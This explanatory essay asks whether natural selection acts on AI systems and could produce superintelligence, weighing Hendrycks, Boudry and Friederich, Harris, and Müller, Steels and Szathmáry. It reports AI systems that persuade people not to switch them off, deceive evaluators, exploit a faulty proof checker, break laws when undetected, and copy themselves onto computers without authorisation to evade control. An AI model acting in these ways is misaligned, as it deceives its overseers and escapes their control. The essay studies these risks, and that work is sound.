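Yudkowsky and Soares treat human evolution as a precedent for AI, and Kurzweil treats AI as the next stage of a long trend. Both arguments could be right even if natural selection never acted on AI systems. Other writers argue that AI may itself be evolving, in the same sense as bacteria or birds, because people copy some systems more than others and the successful ones influence what developers build next. If so, selection might produce a superintelligence that nobody planned, as it produced the human brain.

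The English novelist Samuel Butler made an early version of this argument in "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863), published four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world" and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that many such predictions assume evolution always drives life towards greater intelligence. Gould's account of how complexity spreads is a good reason to doubt that assumption. A sound version of Butler's argument has to show both that selection acts on AI systems and that it favours intelligence.

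### Do AI systems meet the conditions for selection?

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires DNA: variation, inheritance and differences in how fast variants spread. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems meet all three.

Developers copy models onto more computers, fine-tune them (train them further for a particular job), distil them (train a new model on an older one's outputs) and withdraw them.

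| Practice | Effect on variation | What the next system inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | None | Everything |
| Fine-tuning | Adds a variant | Most of the original network, slightly changed |
| Distillation | Adds a variant, often of a different design | Behaviour, but not the network itself |
| Withdrawal | Removes a variant | Nothing, unless successors reuse its methods or outputs |

Developers reuse the designs, data and training environments that worked before, so even a model trained from scratch inherits something from earlier ones. An AI system can also pass on what it has learned, which is rare in biological inheritance. *Instrumental succession* compares pretraining with Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of acquired characteristics, because the model absorbs habits of speech that people picked up during their lives.

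The third condition holds because companies run more copies of the models that attract more work. Hendrycks illustrates this kind of selection with web browsers. Microsoft made Internet Explorer hard to avoid, but users left it for faster and more reliable browsers, and the company issued its last version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the technology behind Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a competing browser.

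Suppose a new variant of a model starts with 1 per cent of all deployments, and the ratio of its deployments to its rival's grows by 10 per cent a month. After n months the ratio is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ.

| Time | Ratio to rival | Share of deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 years | 0.10 | 9% |
| 4 years | 0.98 | 49% |
| 6 years | 9.65 | 91% |

The variant looks unimportant for two years and then takes over in the next four. But few models stay in use for that long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra thirteen months after GPT-5. An advantage of 10 per cent a month is therefore too small to make one model dominant, although 50 per cent a month would give it half the market in under a year. Over longer periods, selection acts mainly on traits that pass from one model to the next, such as a cheap design, a training method or a tendency to flatter users.

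The number of deployments is also an imperfect measure of reproduction, because a popular model may contribute nothing to its successors. Developers may instead train all of them with a method from an experimental model that no customer used.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. AI systems meet them, but so do browsers, cars and breakfast cereals, so meeting them is weak evidence about what AI systems will become.

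### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks's two main claims are that competition between companies and between countries will weaken people's control over AI, so that selection decides which systems survive, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. By selfish behaviour he means behaviour that spreads an organism's or system's own information, often at others' expense. This doesn't require selfish intentions. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread faster than genes for caring for all cubs alike.

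In his scenario, companies first use AI for routine tasks and check its work carefully. After months without a serious mistake, they drop the checks to save money. Later they give their AI agents open-ended goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do.

Some agents then do better than others. Suppose one has the instruction "never break the law" and another has "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. It should therefore earn more, and other companies will copy it. For similar reasons, Hendrycks expects selection to favour agents that are useful or only appear to be. He also expects it to favour agents that gain money and influence, because they can achieve more of their goals, and agents that persuade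 people not to switch them off, because they remain available for copying.

The argument that competition favours the less law-abiding agent depends on how well the law is enforced. If the authorities catch one offence in ten and fine the company twenty times what it gained, breaking the law loses money on average, and competition would favour the more law-abiding agent.

Hendrycks also expects AI to evolve through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. That is plausible if a generation is a small edit to a program. But if each generation needs a three-month training run, only 320 generations fit in an 80-year lifetime.

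He mostly takes it for granted that AI will eventually surpass people in every domain, and uses selection to predict how superintelligent AI will behave. But he also says that more accurate, efficient and adaptable agents are more likely to spread, which gives selection some role in making AI more capable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, adds that some AI systems may help people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand. If companies value that help, selection will favour systems that are good at AI research.

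### Wolves, dogs and language models

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be Darwinian to varying degrees along several dimensions. In the clearest cases, variation comes from small random changes, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and no one plans which offspring survive. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from any number of earlier systems, and choose which systems to keep.

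The last difference matters most. Breeders have produced many gentle, obedient kinds of dog, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. The dogs varied in temperament, inherited it, and differed in how many offspring they had. This met all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet the result was the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" during his argument. They say he uses the broad meaning, which includes breeding, to argue that selection acts on AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

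A population is domesticated, in their sense, when people control its reproduction. Today's AI meets that test. OpenAI decided what to build after GPT-4 and when to release it, so GPT-5 did not arise from competition among models in the wild. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI for lethality, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs.

Breeding is also a more direct route to superintelligence than blind selection, because AI companies can deliberately select for intelligence, and many do. But a forecast based on breeding depends on what the companies want and can achieve, and Darwin's theory adds little to it.

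The comparison is weakest for markets, because a market can produce results that no company or customer chose. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because airlines lost passengers and money after accidents. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as it spread. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation or nuclear power, since it has far more uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works.

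They add that breeders managed without understanding genetics. But their own example of potato breeding weakens this argument. Breeders sometimes produced poisonous varieties by accident, even though they fully controlled which plants reproduced. Controlling reproduction lets people reject only the bad traits they notice, and an AI user can't always tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct.

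An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so this can't explain how selfishness evolved. Their reply works for deliberate scheming, but it doesn't cover a system with no motives whose answers happen to impress evaluators more than they should. Developers would still keep that system, and its successors would inherit the tendency.

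Finally, Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind selection would return even if AI took charge of its own development. They reason that a superintelligent system would plan its successors much more carefully than people can, so selection should matter less as intelligence grows. But if many systems each planned their own successors, selection would still act between lineages, because the systems whose plans produced the most copies would become more common.

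### Evolution on a tree of designs

Harris (2026) models this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Biological mutations are small and random, and another mutation can often reverse them. An AI that designs its successor may change almost everything at once, and its descendants are very unlikely to return to the same design. Harris therefore represents AI evolution as an infinite tree, with the first program at the root and branches from each program to the successors it might propose.

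People control only part of the process. They decide how much computing each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness, f. They can refuse to run a proposed successor, but they can't choose which successors a program proposes. If Q(n, m) is the probability that program m proposes program n, and y(m) is the current amount of program m, the amount of program n in the next generation is

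y′(n) = Σ Q(n, m) · f(m) · y(m),

where the sum runs over all the current programs.

A program can have high fitness and still have fewer descendants in the long run than a less fit one. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. A's lineage then stays the same size, while B's grows by 20 per cent each generation and is larger from the eighth generation onwards. Harris calls a lineage's long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 1.2 for B.

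He gives another example in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The root has a fitness of 1, its successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and each later change is half the size of the one before. A lineage that improves every time approaches a fitness of 2, while one that starts with a step down never exceeds 1. The fitter first successor and its descendants make up 50 per cent of the population in the first generation, 75 in the second, 90 in the third and about 96 in the fourth.

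In general, however, fitness need not rise. If each program proposes only one successor, and that successor is always worse, people have nothing better to select. Harris proves that fitness rises to its highest reachable level under two further assumptions, that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness already reached while other programs keep producing new variants. Developers can do something similar by storing an old model and returning to it if its successors are worse.

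The guarantee is much weaker if the only safeguard is that each program has a 10 per cent chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Average fitness may then fluctuate forever, and its long-run geometric mean is only certain to reach a tenth of the highest reachable level.

Even the stronger result doesn't predict superintelligence. Fitness in the model is whatever people reward with computing power, so if they reward low cost, the population converges on cheap programs. The highest reachable level depends on what the first program and its descendants can propose, and may be well below superintelligence. The theorem also doesn't establish how many generations the process takes.

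The model does support part of Hendrycks's case. Suppose real capability can add up to 10 units to a program's fitness, and deceiving human evaluators can add up to 4 more. If the two evolve independently and their effects add up, the population evolves towards 14 units under the locking assumptions, maximizing both capability and deception. Harris suggests judging programs by objective tests instead of human opinion. Programs might still exploit faults in the tests, as the agents at Genewein and colleagues' simulated conference exploited a faulty proof checker, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people.

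Harris leaves out communication between AI systems, and branches of his tree never merge. Developers constantly combine ideas from different models, so a lineage with poor successors could recover if developers added ideas from a better one.

### Could AI become a new kind of life?

In 2026, the virus specialist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry published a warning about "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reproduced in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the goals and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment and selection arises without anyone's direction. Boudry and Friederich make nearly the same distinction when they describe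 domesticated AI "going feral".

AI in an ecosystem could adapt faster than any organism. It could improve itself by design and pass on what it had learned, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. It could also take useful code from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance genes from other bacteria. The comparison weakens Boudry and Friederich's suggestion that selection has less effect when lineages exchange traits. Exchange helps resistance spread among bacteria, even though it makes their family tree harder to draw.

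Imperfect attempts to control AI systems could make matters worse. TechRadar's *Experts warn evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports researchers' warning that these attempts would select for the ability to escape. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI are running and a security program deletes all but the thousand that hide best. If the survivors keep copying themselves, the next million will all be good at hiding.

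None of this requires much intelligence, since viruses spread well without brains. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees with the three researchers that people focus too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. They think evolvable AI might become dangerous long before reaching it. If they are right, selection in the wild could produce AI that is hard to get rid of but far from superintelligent.

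Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close this is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he classes their examples from current AI development as domestication, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite one experiment in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and another in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves onto other computers without authorisation. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. Evolution also requires the copies to vary in ways that their own copies inherit.

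Self-copying programs such as computer viruses have been spreading since the 1980s and have not taken over the internet, as a commenter on Boudry's blog points out. This is only partly reassuring, because Boudry and Friederich note that most viruses have no source of mutations, and an AI that could rewrite its own code would have one. But such an AI would also be much harder to hide than a virus, which may take up a few kilobytes. A large model can take up terabytes and needs expensive chips to run.

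Domestication can make a species enormously numerous but less able to survive without people, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild. Some species go feral anyway. An escaped AI would likewise depend on people for electricity and replacement chips, at least until machines could produce both.

One biologist considers this dependence decisive. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* recalls a meeting at which the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, tried to persuade the biologist that computers would evolve into humans' successors. The biologist replies that they can't unless they learn to replicate without human help. This is a reasonable condition for replacing people, but selection doesn't require it, since wheat evolved a great deal while farmers sowed it.

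Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could be a new "major transition", a term he and John Maynard Smith introduced in 1995 for events such as the origin of cells with nuclei. Mills and colleagues explain that the pair defined these transitions mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information. The two biologists also observed that, after a transition, things that once reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, the bacterium that became part of the first complex cells can no longer live alone.

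AI plausibly meets the first criterion, because developers can copy everything that a trained network has learned. It doesn't meet the second, since people still reproduce without AI. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* treats the emergence of a new, higher-level unit of selection as a separate requirement, which human language, the last transition on the 1995 list, also doesn't meet. Whether AI counts as a major transition therefore depends on the definition. Neither definition includes intelligence, and the first cells with nuclei weren't intelligent. Calling AI a major transition therefore wouldn't imply that it will become superintelligent.

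### Does selection reward intelligence or popularity?

Selection favours whatever people copy, which may not be the most capable system. The Price equation, which both Hendrycks and Harris use, separates the effect of selection from the effect of redesign:

change in average trait = effect of selection + average change from parent to offspring.

Suppose half of all deployed systems are copies of a large model with a capability score of 80, and half are copies of a small, cheap model that scores 60. The average is 70. Customers then install three copies of the small model for every copy of the large one, which lowers the average to 65. If a successor that scores 10 points higher then replaces each model, the average rises to 75. AI has become more capable overall because redesign raised the average by 10 points, while selection by customers lowered it by 5.

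Whether customers prefer the more capable model depends on how much its extra reliability is worth to them. For example, they might have to choose between a model that costs 1 cent per task and fails once in a hundred tasks and a better one that costs 20 cents and fails once in a thousand.

| Cost of a failure | Cheap model, average cost per task | Better model, average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
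| $10 | $0.11 | $0.21 |
| $1,000 | $10.01 | $1.20 |

A company sorting customers' emails would choose a cheap model, and one designing aircraft parts would choose a more capable one. Selection can therefore favour both kinds of model at once, as it favours bacteria and elephants. It can also favour specialised models that do one job cheaply, or chatbots that people enjoy using for reasons unrelated to ability.

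A fall in average capability wouldn't prevent superintelligence, which requires only one sufficiently capable system. Sales of cheap, popular models might even fund the research behind it, but they would lead to superintelligence only if the company chose to spend the money on that research and its researchers knew what to try.

Selection would push most directly towards superintelligence if companies gave the most computing power to the systems that designed the best successors. Skill at AI research would then spread. But selection can act only on the designs those systems propose, so progress would continue only as long as they kept finding better ones.
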